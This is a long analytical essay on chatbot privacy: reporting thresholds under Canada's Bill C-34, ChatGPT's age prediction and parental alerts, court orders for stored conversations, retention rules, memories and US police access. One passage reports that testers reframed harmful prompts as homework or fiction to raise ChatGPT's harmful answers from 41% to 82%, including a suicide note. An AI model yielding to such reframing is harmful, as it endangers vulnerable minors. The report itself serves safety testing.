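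Liability also affects whom a company reports. Suppose that failing to report a real attacker costs a company *L* on average in penalties and damages, and that each report costs it *c* in staff time. If every report prevented the attack, the company would save money by reporting anyone whose chance of attacking was above

*c* / *L*.

With *L* at $10 million and *c* at $1,000, that is one in 10,000. Of every 10,000 people just above this line, the company would report 9,999 who would never have attacked anyone. Each of them might lose far more than $1,000, but the company would not bear that loss. If it had to pay $100,000 for each harmless person it reported, the line would rise to about one in 100.

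Bill C-34 sets no specific penalty for a wrongful report. The CCLA, Canada's main civil liberties association, warns that companies will be tempted to "over-comply" with such broad obligations in ways that harm privacy and expression. The Epoch Times piece predicts that companies will send false positives to the police for fear of penalties. That is a good argument against a future reporting duty, but it overstates the effect of the present bill, which has no penalty for failing to report. However, the guidelines could add to the pressure from lawsuits, since a victim's family could cite a company's failure to follow them as evidence of negligence.

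CIPPIC proposes reducing this problem by limiting any reporting duty to what a company discovers in the ordinary course of providing its service, and by never combining it with a duty to search. The crisis rule makes that separation hard to maintain, because if a chatbot must recognize every statement of violent intent, its operator discovers such statements in the ordinary course of business. A reporting duty added in 2031 could then apply to all of them.

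Parliament could avoid this by limiting any duty to threats that an employee has read and judged credible. Some companies would then have a reason to employ fewer reviewers, so the law might also have to set a minimum standard of review.

### Other laws and alternatives to compulsion

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services, which store material for their users, to tell the authorities promptly if they become aware of information that suggests a crime threatening someone's life or safety (Article 18). It also rules out any general obligation to monitor (Article 8). This combination resembles CIPPIC's proposal, although it is not settled whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

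The thresholds differ considerably:

| Rule | Who decides | Threshold | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's statute after *Tarasoff* | Psychotherapist | Serious threat of violence against a reasonably identifiable victim | Legal duty |
| *Smith v. Jones* | Professional bound by confidentiality | Clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable person or group | Permission |
| OpenAI's 2026 policy | Company reviewers | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Company's choice |
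| Guidelines under Bill C-34 | Company | At most, reasonable suspicion of a risk of death or serious injury | Recommendation |
| EU Digital Services Act | Hosting service | Suspicion of a crime that threatens life or safety | Legal duty |

Other recent laws regulate the chatbot's behavior and don't involve the police. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, without identifying anyone. In November 2026, Australia's Parliament passed a broader duty of care that covers chatbots, social media and games. Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* describes minimum safety standards and special protections for under-18s. The Australian Senate's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty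 of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), a committee report, lists risk assessments, age checks and complaint procedures among the main provisions.

Canada's bill is a middle position, with voluntary guidelines and published criteria. One objection to publishing a threshold is that would-be attackers could learn what to leave out. Companies could reduce that risk by publishing the rule for reports but keeping secret the signals their software looks for. Many people who threaten violence also don't plan carefully enough to study a company's policy.

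Audits could reveal when a company publishes sensible criteria but applies them badly. The Commission's inspectors would already have the power to examine a sample of reports and dismissals. If they did so from the first year, the minister could base the recommendation on how often companies had reported harmless people and missed dangerous ones. Parliament should first forbid the inspectors from using the conversations they read for anything else.

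## ChatGPT's age prediction and identity checks

Canada's bill would make companies destroy the information they collect to check a user's age. That rule suits a passport photo, but OpenAI mostly uses age prediction, which estimates from behavior and account data whether a user is a minor. OpenAI also keeps the data on how people use ChatGPT for other reasons. Adults it mistakes for teenagers can use age verification, which establishes age from a document, a face scan or other outside proof.

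### How ChatGPT estimates age

OpenAI began using age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) listed four signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, usage patterns over time, and the user's stated age. By autumn, OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also listed the general topics a person talks about, though the model may have used these from the start. Topics are the most revealing of these signals because they come from the conversations themselves.

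OpenAI has not published how much each signal counts. In outline, the system works like this:

1. Anyone who gives an age of 13 to 17 automatically gets ChatGPT for Teens, the version for minors.
2. For other accounts, a model estimates from the signals whether the user is under 18.
3. If it predicts a minor, ChatGPT turns on the teen protections, even if the user gave an adult's date of birth. OpenAI says it also chooses the safer version when it is unsure or has incomplete information.
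4. The model keeps checking, so a later estimate can move someone out of the adult version. OpenAI then emails the user and offers an age check.
5. An adult can appeal through Persona, an identity-verification company, with a live selfie, a government ID or, in some countries, both. If Persona confirms the user's age, ChatGPT removes the protections and OpenAI stops predicting that account's age.

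Adults can usually skip the appeal and keep using the teen version, but OpenAI may send some users a separate notice that requires them to verify their age.

### Why finding minors means profiling adults

A teenager can easily enter a false date of birth, so OpenAI has to look for minors among users who say they are adults. It cannot know in advance which of them gave a false date, so its age prediction model has to assess them all, and keep assessing them because its predictions can change.

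The system infers only an age category for each user, but a similar model, given suitable examples to learn from, could use the same signals from users' habits and conversations to estimate whether someone is pregnant, in debt or religious. OpenAI has not announced any such model, but it already has much of what it would need to build one.

Users can stop the predictions by verifying their age, but the settings menu does not show that option to accounts that OpenAI already classes as adult. The simplest way to stop the profiling is therefore available mainly to people whose age the model got wrong. Other adults can email OpenAI to object.

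### How often the estimate is wrong

OpenAI has not published error rates for its age prediction system. The best-known figure is from the Wall Street Journal, which reported that the system had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. About 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so that rate would misclassify about 12 million of them.

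There is no comparable figure for adults classed as minors, though TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some were getting stuck in teen mode and felt that proving their age would invade their privacy. Suppose ChatGPT has 1 billion weekly users, including 100 million minors, and puts 88% of those minors in the teen version. The number of adults who join them depends on the other error rate:

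| Adults wrongly classed as minors | Adults in the teen version | Share of teen-version users who are minors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 million | 91% |
| 5% | 45 million | 66% |
| 10% | 90 million | 49% |

Minors are far more common than people plotting an attack, so even a mediocre model is often right when it flags someone as a minor. Being mistaken for a minor also harms an adult much less than a police visit would. But even a 1% error rate would force 9 million adults to choose between a restricted product and an identity check. The table also makes the model look better than it is, because it counts teenagers who gave their real age, whom the model did not have to find.

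Outside tests suggest that the system misses some obvious minors. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026 by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, describes test accounts that researchers registered as adults'. Over many days, none of the accounts switched to the teen version, even when the testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. This appears to conflict with OpenAI's promise to choose the safer version when it has incomplete information. However, the test accounts may not have resembled real teenagers' accounts in other ways, and OpenAI announced a stronger version of the system later that month.

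### What the estimate now controls

In January, the age estimate determined whether ChatGPT limited five kinds of content: graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or violent role play, depictions of self-harm, and material that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting.

OpenAI also wanted age prediction so that it could offer erotic text chats to adults. Its advisory board on wellbeing unanimously opposed the plan, partly because minors would find ways to access the chats. In March the company postponed the feature indefinitely but did not abandon it.

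ChatGPT for Teens followed on August 18, according to *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* (Constantin, 2026). The teen version changed how the chatbot behaves as well as which topics it avoids. ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, call itself a friend or imply that it has feelings. It also reminds them more often to take a break, and can switch at set hours to a study mode that guides them toward an answer.

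On October 30 OpenAI announced plans to start limiting practical information about weapons and security systems within a few weeks. Constantin reported that the limit would apply to teen accounts even when a question looked harmless and the user showed no sign of violent intent. An adult hunter or locksmith whom the model misclassifies as a teenager could therefore lose useful answers. Each new limit makes such errors more harmful, even if they don't become more frequent.

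OpenAI also uses the estimate to withhold ads from accounts that it predicts belong to minors. This protects children, but it also gives OpenAI a financial reason to class doubtful accounts as adult, because it earns no advertising revenue from adults placed in the teen version. The help page neither mentions nor rules out using the estimate to choose which ads adults see. It refers readers to OpenAI's general privacy policy for the permitted uses of a person's age.

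OpenAI also uses its age categories for statistics. In October it reported that teenagers spent an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). If OpenAI counted only the teenagers it had identified, these figures leave out those it classified as adults, who may use ChatGPT quite differently.

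OpenAI announced most of these changes, and nearly all of them are meant to protect minors, so they do not fit Koops's definition of function creep very well. A less visible change affects whether OpenAI trains new models on teenagers' chats. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, a help page from about August, listed this setting as off by default for teenagers with a linked parent. By late November, OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* listed it as on by default. Unless one of the pages is mistaken, OpenAI reversed the default within about three months, and a parent who did not compare the pages could easily have missed it.

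### Alerts to parents

Parental controls, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, work only if a parent and a teenager link their accounts. Either can end the link, and OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does so. The parent cannot read the teenager's conversations. Alerts to the parent briefly describe the concern and any action against the account, without quoting what the teenager wrote.

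The alerts to parents first covered signs of acute distress. In July 2026 OpenAI added alerts for accounts it closes over violence. By late November the alerts also covered possible eating disorders, as well as chats that ChatGPT ends and accounts that are temporarily suspended over violence, though OpenAI was still rolling out the last two. Trained reviewers check concerns about self-harm and eating disorders before OpenAI sends an alert. Alerts about violence "may follow a different review process", which OpenAI does not describe. Since ChatGPT can end a chat automatically, a parent might be alerted to a conversation that no employee has read.

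The age estimate could also affect whether OpenAI calls the police about a suicidal user, because its exception allowing such calls covers emergencies in which it believes the user is a minor and cannot reach a parent. OpenAI might therefore call the police about an adult in crisis whom the model mistook for a teenager.

Two groups tested the alerts in 2026 and found that they often failed to arrive. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that now calls itself the Center for Countering Digital Harm, published *Safety Not Found* in November. Its researchers set up four accounts for 13-year-olds, one each in Britain, Ireland, the United States and Canada, and linked each to a parent account. They used the teen accounts to ask ChatGPT about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. The Irish parent account received two alerts, the British one received one and the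 other two received none, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026). All three concerned suicide or self-harm.

OpenAI had never promised alerts about drugs, so the lack of them is not a malfunction. The missing eating disorder alerts are more serious because OpenAI had announced them in August, unless CCDH ran its tests before those alerts were working. Four accounts are too few to estimate how often alerts fail, but it is worrying that two of them produced none.

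The Youth AI Safety Institute received no alerts from more than a dozen newly linked accounts on which testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. OpenAI replied that alerts can take several hours to start working after accounts are linked, and that most of the tests had probably ended by then, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), which cites Reuters. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked long enough for alerts to work.

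Only accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics produced alerts. The institute concluded that the system depends on a user's accumulated history rather than on how serious a message is. If so, OpenAI is assessing a teenager's state of mind over weeks, which is more intrusive than checking single messages and may be too slow in an emergency. OpenAI could have good reason to be cautious about sending alerts, since almost two-thirds of those in the Lawrence school district turned out to be non-issues. It could help settle the matter by publishing how many alerts it sends and how many parents find them justified.

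### Identity documents and the Discord breach

Persona deletes a user's selfie or ID within seven days of the check, according to OpenAI. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimate of the person's age, and users may cover the number on their ID before photographing it. These are fairly good terms, but the images still exist for several days, and users have to trust a second company.

In October 2025 Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, disclosed that hackers had accessed data held by a customer-service contractor. About 70,000 users may have had photographs of their government IDs exposed. Many had sent them in to appeal after Discord judged them too young. The hackers claimed to have far more, which Discord denied.

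The appeals were the weak point because support staff needed to see the documents and the support system stored them. ChatGPT also uses documents and selfies mainly for appeals, so if its model mistakes more adults for minors, more people will send them to Persona.

A short retention period limits how many documents a thief can steal. A company that received 10,000 documents a day and kept each for seven days would hold about 70,000 at any time, the same number as in the Discord breach. If it kept them for a year, it would hold 3.65 million. For a service as large as ChatGPT, even seven days' retention could still leave a great many documents to steal. Deleting each one as soon as the check was over would reduce the number to almost none.

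### Ways to prove age while revealing less

A phone can estimate age from a face without sending the picture anywhere, so the company learns only the result. But the estimate can put people near the age limit on the wrong side of it. Suppose the estimates are right on average and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. About 37% of 17-year-olds would then pass as 18 or over. Requiring an estimated age of at least 25 would cut that to about 0.4%, but it would also reject about 95% of 20-year-olds, who would need another proof of age. People can also fool the camera, as British users did in July 2025 when they got past Discord's face check by showing it a video game character.

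App stores can supply an age signal instead. Apple lets parents share a child's age range with an app without giving the date of birth. In October 2025 California enacted a law, written to take effect in January 2027, that requires operating systems to ask for a user's age when someone sets up a device. Apps then receive one of four ranges: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. ChatGPT could then get a user's age range without studying their conversations. But the signal is only as reliable as the age someone entered, and it is less useful on a shared family tablet. It also reveals which users are children to every app that receives it, and it puts Apple and Google in charge of the system.

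Cryptographic proofs can reveal the least. They work roughly like this:

1. A government office or a bank checks a person's identity once and puts a digitally signed credential, which includes the date of birth, on the person's phone.
2. A website asks whether the user is over 18.
3. The phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that it holds a genuine credential with an early enough date of birth. The proof does not reveal the date, the name or the signature.
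4. The website checks the proof against the issuer's public key and learns only that the user is over 18.

By comparison, a full date of birth narrows a person down to about one in 29,000, if birthdays are spread evenly over 80 years. In a well-designed system, the website and the issuer also cannot identify the person behind a proof by comparing records. The European Commission published a design for an age-check app in July 2025, and Google released software for such proofs the same month.

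These proofs also have drawbacks. They exclude people who have no suitable ID or phone, and a child can borrow a parent's phone. An adult could sell proofs to hundreds of teenagers, and the anonymity that protects honest users makes this hard to detect. The proofs also don't hide anything else a user does. If someone proves their age anonymously and then logs in to ChatGPT under their own name, OpenAI still knows who they are, though it would no longer have a reason to estimate their age.

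### Laws that require age checks and rules against reuse

Several governments now require some services to check users' ages. Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required sites that allow pornography, and many that allow content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, to use "highly effective" age checks. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide revenue. Since December 2025, Australia has required large social networks to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify visitors' ages.

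Rules for chatbots often depend on what the company knows about its users. California's SB 243 gives extra protection to users whom a companion chatbot's operator knows to be minors, so operators have some reason to avoid finding out users' ages. The state's app-store law treats a company that receives the age signal as knowing the user's age range, so the company can't claim ignorance.

OpenAI also faces pressure from lawsuits. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Oregon sued the company in November 2026, alleging that it had endangered children and misled parents about ChatGPT's safety.

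Some of these laws also restrict what companies do with the data. Texas forbids companies that check age from keeping identifying information. Australia requires social networks to destroy the data they collect for age checks once it has served its purpose, and largely bars other uses. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from showing minors ads based on profiling, but does not require them to process additional personal data to find out who is a minor.

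US law generally requires a parent's consent before a company collects personal data from a child under 13, but a company may need personal data to find out that a user is under 13. In February 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said it would not take action under that law against general-audience services that collect and use data solely to check age. The companies must also delete the data promptly, keep it secure, tell users about it, choose a reasonably accurate method and share the data only with contractors they have reason to trust. The FTC can withdraw this enforcement policy, which does not limit the reuse of adults' data in general.

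All these limits work better for documents than for behavior. Persona can delete a passport photo after a week, but the signals behind an age prediction include conversations that users want to keep and records that OpenAI needs to run the service, so OpenAI cannot delete them in the same way. A useful rule for age prediction would instead cover the estimate and the model that produces it. It could require OpenAI to keep only the current age category, and forbid it to use the estimate for advertising to adults or to train similar models for other personal traits.

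### The case for stricter checks

Child-safety groups can point out that every protection for teenagers depends on recognizing them. If a 13-year-old registers as an adult and the model misses it, they get neither the content limits nor the parental alerts. The Youth AI Safety Institute cites a survey in which 67% of Americans aged 9 to 17 had used AI chatbots, and 40% of the whole age group mentioned ChatGPT. Shops do not take a child's word about their age when selling alcohol, and a chatbot that discusses suicide or sex with a child can also do serious harm.

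The institute wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safe for them. Enforcing that would require much stricter checks on adults, many of whom would probably have to show identity documents. The ban would also deprive many teenagers of a tool they use for schoolwork.

Better age checks would not fix ChatGPT's protections for minors. CCDH's test accounts already had the birth dates of 13-year-olds, yet 41% of the answers to its 120 initial prompts were harmful by its definition. The researchers then rephrased the prompts that had produced safe answers, for example as homework or fiction, and the total rose to 82%. One such request produced a "final goodbye" note to the child's parents in under a minute.

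Stricter checks need not mean more surveillance, however. A single cryptographic proof of age would be harder for a teenager to fake than a date of birth, and OpenAI could stop profiling adults who supplied one. It already stops profiling adults who pass a check by Persona, so it would mainly need to accept a proof that reveals less and offer that option to all adults, including those the model has correctly classified as adults.

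## Court orders and warrants for stored ChatGPT conversations

ChatGPT saves ordinary conversations indefinitely unless the user deletes them, whereas Persona, which checks ages for OpenAI, is supposed to delete a selfie within seven days. OpenAI stores conversations so that users can return to them, but police and courts can demand them for other purposes. The largest known demand came from newspapers in a copyright case and involved millions of people who had nothing to do with the dispute.

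### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models. The Times and other publishers also want to show that ChatGPT reproduces their articles, and the best evidence of this is in users' conversations.

In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles evidence in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, refused to make OpenAI preserve everything. She asked whether it could instead set aside or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI had not told her whether it would, and she then ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (Wang, 2025). The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

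According to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API). It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans or businesses with a zero data retention agreement. Individuals therefore lost the power to delete their chats that many large organizations kept.

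In *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), OpenAI objected in June that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. District judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection. He suggested that OpenAI's user agreement allowed the company to keep data for legal proceedings, according to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*.

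A ChatGPT user also tried to join the case, calling the order a "nationwide mass surveillance program". Wang rejected that description because a private company was keeping its own data for a lawsuit. The order gave nobody a new power to search users' chats, but it preserved conversations that would otherwise have disappeared, and other people could then ask for them.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025. In an October update to Lightcap's statement, the company said it would still store some data from April to September, though none from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or Britain. The period probably starts before the May order because chats deleted in April were still awaiting permanent removal when it was issued. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could open the data, and only to meet legal obligations. Those limits could still allow disclosure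 to the police, since complying with a search warrant is a legal obligation.

### How a legal hold overrides deletion

A legal hold is an instruction to keep possible evidence for a lawsuit or investigation. For a deleted chat, it works roughly like this:

1. The user deletes the chat, which disappears from the account at once.
2. OpenAI schedules the chat for permanent deletion within 30 days.
3. If a hold applies, OpenAI cancels that deletion and keeps the chat in separate storage.
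4. The chat stays there until the hold ends. The user has no way to remove it and may never know that it still exists.

OpenAI has not technically broken its promise to delete conversations, because the promise excludes data it must keep for legal reasons. Under American law, a company must also preserve relevant evidence once it can foresee a lawsuit, even without a court order, and a judge can penalize it if it keeps deleting that evidence.

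The publishers allege that OpenAI destroyed evidence by deleting about a third of all user conversation data in the month after the Times sued, according to *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*. They also argue that people who use ChatGPT to get around paywalls are especially likely to delete their chats. Users, however, may see these deletions as OpenAI keeping its promise to delete their chats.

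### The order to hand over 20 million conversations

The publishers first wanted 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025). In July 2025 they asked the court for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, and the publishers accepted. In October OpenAI offered instead to search the 20 million itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work.

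Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample on November 7. OpenAI had drawn it at random from consumer conversations between December 2022 and November 2024, leaving out business and API customers.

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025), filed in its appeal, called the transfer of 20 million conversations one of the largest transfers of private personal information that a federal district court had ever approved. It argued that, by the publishers' own estimate, between 0.001% and 0.006% of the conversations, or 200 to 1,200, were potentially useful. But the publishers had a good reason to want the rest. OpenAI's defense is fair use, which permits some copying without permission and depends partly on what people normally do with ChatGPT. The few copied passages alone cannot show how rare copying is. If OpenAI ran the search, the publishers would also have to trust its choice of search terms.

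Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards he considered sufficient: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI had removed identifying details, and a protective order restricted use of the data. He also distinguished the chats from secret wiretaps, because users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI. He reviewed Wang's rulings only for clear error and found them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as quoted by the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

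Sampling protects most conversations but does less for frequent users. Suppose OpenAI drew the 20 million evenly from 20 billion conversations, so that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection. Someone with *n* conversations would then have at least one in the sample with probability

1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>.

That is about 10% for a person with 100 conversations and 63% for a person with 1,000.

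Removing names and passwords also doesn't guarantee anonymity, because someone who mentions an unusual job, a small town and an illness may be easy to recognize. The rules for accessing the conversations matter more here. OpenAI has complied with the order, and its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing material that isn't directly relevant.

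OpenAI also argues that Anthropic's willingness to produce five million conversations in another case set no precedent, and objects that Wang and the Times relied on it. Even so, once one company hands over millions of chats, it is harder for the next to persuade a judge that such a demand is unthinkable.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. They date from before the company installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) describe the conversations as anonymous and "recently discovered". If OpenAI had overlooked that many conversations, its users are unlikely to know what it has kept.

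On July 9, the publishers asked the judge to sanction OpenAI. They accused the company of hiding important evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*, 2026). According to the motion, OpenAI spent two years concealing that it could search its training data and chat logs for the publishers' articles, and this emerged only when lawyers questioned one of its witnesses a second time (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times*, 2026). The publishers also allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations or made them unsearchable (CADE Project, *New York Times-led group seeks sanctions against OpenAI in copyright case*, 2026).

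The allegation about searching also matters to users, because a tool that can find a newspaper's sentence in billions of chats can find any other sentence. As of November 2, the court had not ruled on whether OpenAI's copying was fair use, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

### How long companies keep ordinary and flagged chats

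The main consumer chatbots have different retention rules. The row for Google describes the rules it published for its Gemini chatbot in 2025.

| Company | Ordinary chats | Deleted chats | Flagged or reviewed chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them | Removed within 30 days, with exceptions | Longer if needed for security or legal reasons |
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes them | Normally removed within 30 days | Text up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 years |
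| Google | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting | Removed, except for chats that reviewers have read | Up to 3 years, separated from the account |

OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* also exempts a deleted chat from the 30-day rule if OpenAI had already removed identifying details and separated the chat from the user's account. According to *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, a "temporary" chat does not appear in the user's history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Google kept Gemini chats for up to 72 hours even if the user had turned off activity history.

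Anthropic's long retention period for safety scores is the most unusual of these rules. A score takes up little space and can help identify someone who repeatedly breaks the rules, but Anthropic may keep it for five years after deleting the conversation. In the sixth year, Anthropic might still have a score suggesting that a user had planned violence, but no longer have the text showing that the user was writing a screenplay.

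A clause of Anthropic's privacy policy, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, also lets the company use conversations flagged for safety review to improve its models, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic limits this use to detecting harmful content, enforcing its policies and safety research. But the user still loses control over a chat because a classifier flagged it, perhaps wrongly.

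Zero data retention shows that a company can run a language model without keeping the conversations. Under such an agreement, OpenAI does not log what a business customer sends or what the model answers, so it has no stored text to hand over if a court later orders it to. According to OpenAI's 2025 developer documentation, the company would still keep an image for manual review if its scanner detected possible child sexual abuse material. Features that depend on storage, such as uploaded files, did not qualify, and Anthropic's version allowed it to keep the results of its safety classifiers. The customer may also store the conversations on its own servers.

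Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, told Bloomberg Law that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect all this data (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*). That is too simple for consumers, because many of them want to find last month's recipe or continue an old project. OpenAI could still delete inactive chats after a year unless the user chose to keep them, as Google does after 18 months.

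### What ChatGPT stores in its memory

ChatGPT also keeps short notes about a user, called memories, to make later answers more relevant. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined these notes in the data of 80 regular users, who had requested their records from OpenAI under the GDPR and donated them to the researchers. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories about 65 of them, an average of about 32 each.

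The researchers looked for words such as "remember" or "save" in the message before each memory. Only 84 messages, or 4%, contained such a request, so ChatGPT had apparently created the other 96% of memories without being asked. The true share of unrequested memories may be somewhat lower, because the search would miss requests phrased differently, and many participants came from countries where English is not the main language.

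Dash and colleagues then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classify the memories:

- 28% contained personal data as the GDPR defines it.
- 7% contained data in the GDPR's specially protected categories, such as health. More than half of participants had at least one of these, and 35% had a memory about their health.
- 52% described the user's state of mind, most often a wish or goal. One example concerned a fear of failure in major career decisions.

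OpenAI's policy was not to remember sensitive information unless the user asked, so the health entries suggest that the policy often failed. The legal categories are the least certain part of the study, since the model agreed with human annotators on them only 74% of the time, compared with 93% for states of mind.

Most memories were accurate. GPT-4o classified 77% as repeating or paraphrasing something the user had written and another 14% as following logically from it. The remaining 9% had weak support or none, although some of these may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not have access to. One participant asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. Another apparently wanted a more interesting job for a character, and ChatGPT recorded the new job as a fact about a person.

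Such mistakes are harmless in a music recommendation but could mislead an investigator. A list of 32 memories is also much quicker to read than years of chats. Under the rules OpenAI published when it introduced the feature in 2024, deleting a chat did not delete the memories drawn from it, so a summary of the deleted chat could remain.

The researchers also trained models to rephrase questions so that they reveal less. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a request for strategies for quitting. More than 94% of the rephrased questions did not link the sensitive fact to the user. Rephrasing would keep the fact out of ChatGPT's memory, but only if the software rephrased the question before OpenAI received it.

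### What American police need

In the United States, the main statute on police access to stored messages is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. In practice, the police usually need the following:

| What the police want | What they need | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, login times and internet addresses | A subpoena | Usually a prosecutor or agency, without a judge |
| Other account records | A court order based on specific facts that make the records relevant | A judge |
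| Conversations | A search warrant based on probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime | A judge |
| Any of these in an emergency | A request that explains the danger | The company, which may refuse |

Emergency requests rely on the same exception as OpenAI's own reports of violent threats, and the company must believe in good faith that the disclosure cannot wait. Judges can forbid a company from telling a user about a demand, so the user may not learn of a search until long afterward.

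The act covers email and remote storage, and Congress passed it long before people could converse with a company's software. The act is also unclear about what a company infers about its users. A court would probably treat a memory that quotes a chat as content, which requires a warrant. A safety score or an age estimate looks more like an ordinary business record, so the police might get it more easily, even though the company derived it from the same conversation.

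The Fourth Amendment's protection of stored ChatGPT conversations is also uncertain. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose that protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialed telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). But a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the police need a warrant for the contents of email, even though the provider holds a copy.

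In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court also limited the doctrine. The police had obtained 127 days of location records from a robbery suspect's phone company without a warrant. The court held, by five votes to four, that they had needed one, because the records gave a detailed picture of the suspect's life and nobody can really avoid creating them. The court called its decision narrow and did not say which other records it would protect.

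Chatbot conversations resemble email in their content and may reveal more than a location history. The government could argue that people choose to type to a chatbot, unlike carrying a phone, and that the user is writing to the company's own product. The comparison with email seems stronger, since people can also choose not to send email. If courts accept that comparison, police will need a warrant for conversations regardless of what Congress does with the 1986 act, but account data will still have much less protection.

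### From a prompt to a person

Investigators normally use a warrant to obtain a suspect's messages, but they can also use one to find out who wrote a particular message. In October 2025, Forbes reported the first known warrant of this second kind for ChatGPT. An undercover agent from the Department of Homeland Security was talking to the suspected administrator of child abuse websites, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts, including one about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The government then obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to provide information on whoever had entered the prompts.

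OpenAI handed over some data, but investigators identified the man by other means, partly from details he had revealed about his connection to the US military. The case was easy for a judge because the crime was serious, the agent already had a particular suspect, and very few people would have typed those prompts.

A search for a more common question would identify many more innocent people. If one in 100,000 of a billion users had asked how long a certain poison takes to work, the search would return 10,000 people, nearly all of them students, novelists or curious people. To find them, OpenAI would have to search everyone's conversations for a purpose the police had chosen. The ability to run such a search is a general surveillance capability in the narrow sense, and it depends more on the stored conversations than on any safety classifier.

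American courts have considered similar warrants for Google searches. After an arson attack in Denver killed five members of a family, police asked Google who had searched for the address. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), Colorado's Supreme Court recognized a privacy interest in search history but allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. In *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld a rape conviction, and the lead opinion found no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary Google searches. People usually tell a chatbot more than they type into a search box, so a court could treat the two differently.

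### Why 146 requests do not measure the capability

From January to June 2026, governments sent OpenAI 620 requests for data other than content, 146 for content and 28 in emergencies. If a billion people use ChatGPT, the content requests amount to about one for every 7 million users. But OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026).

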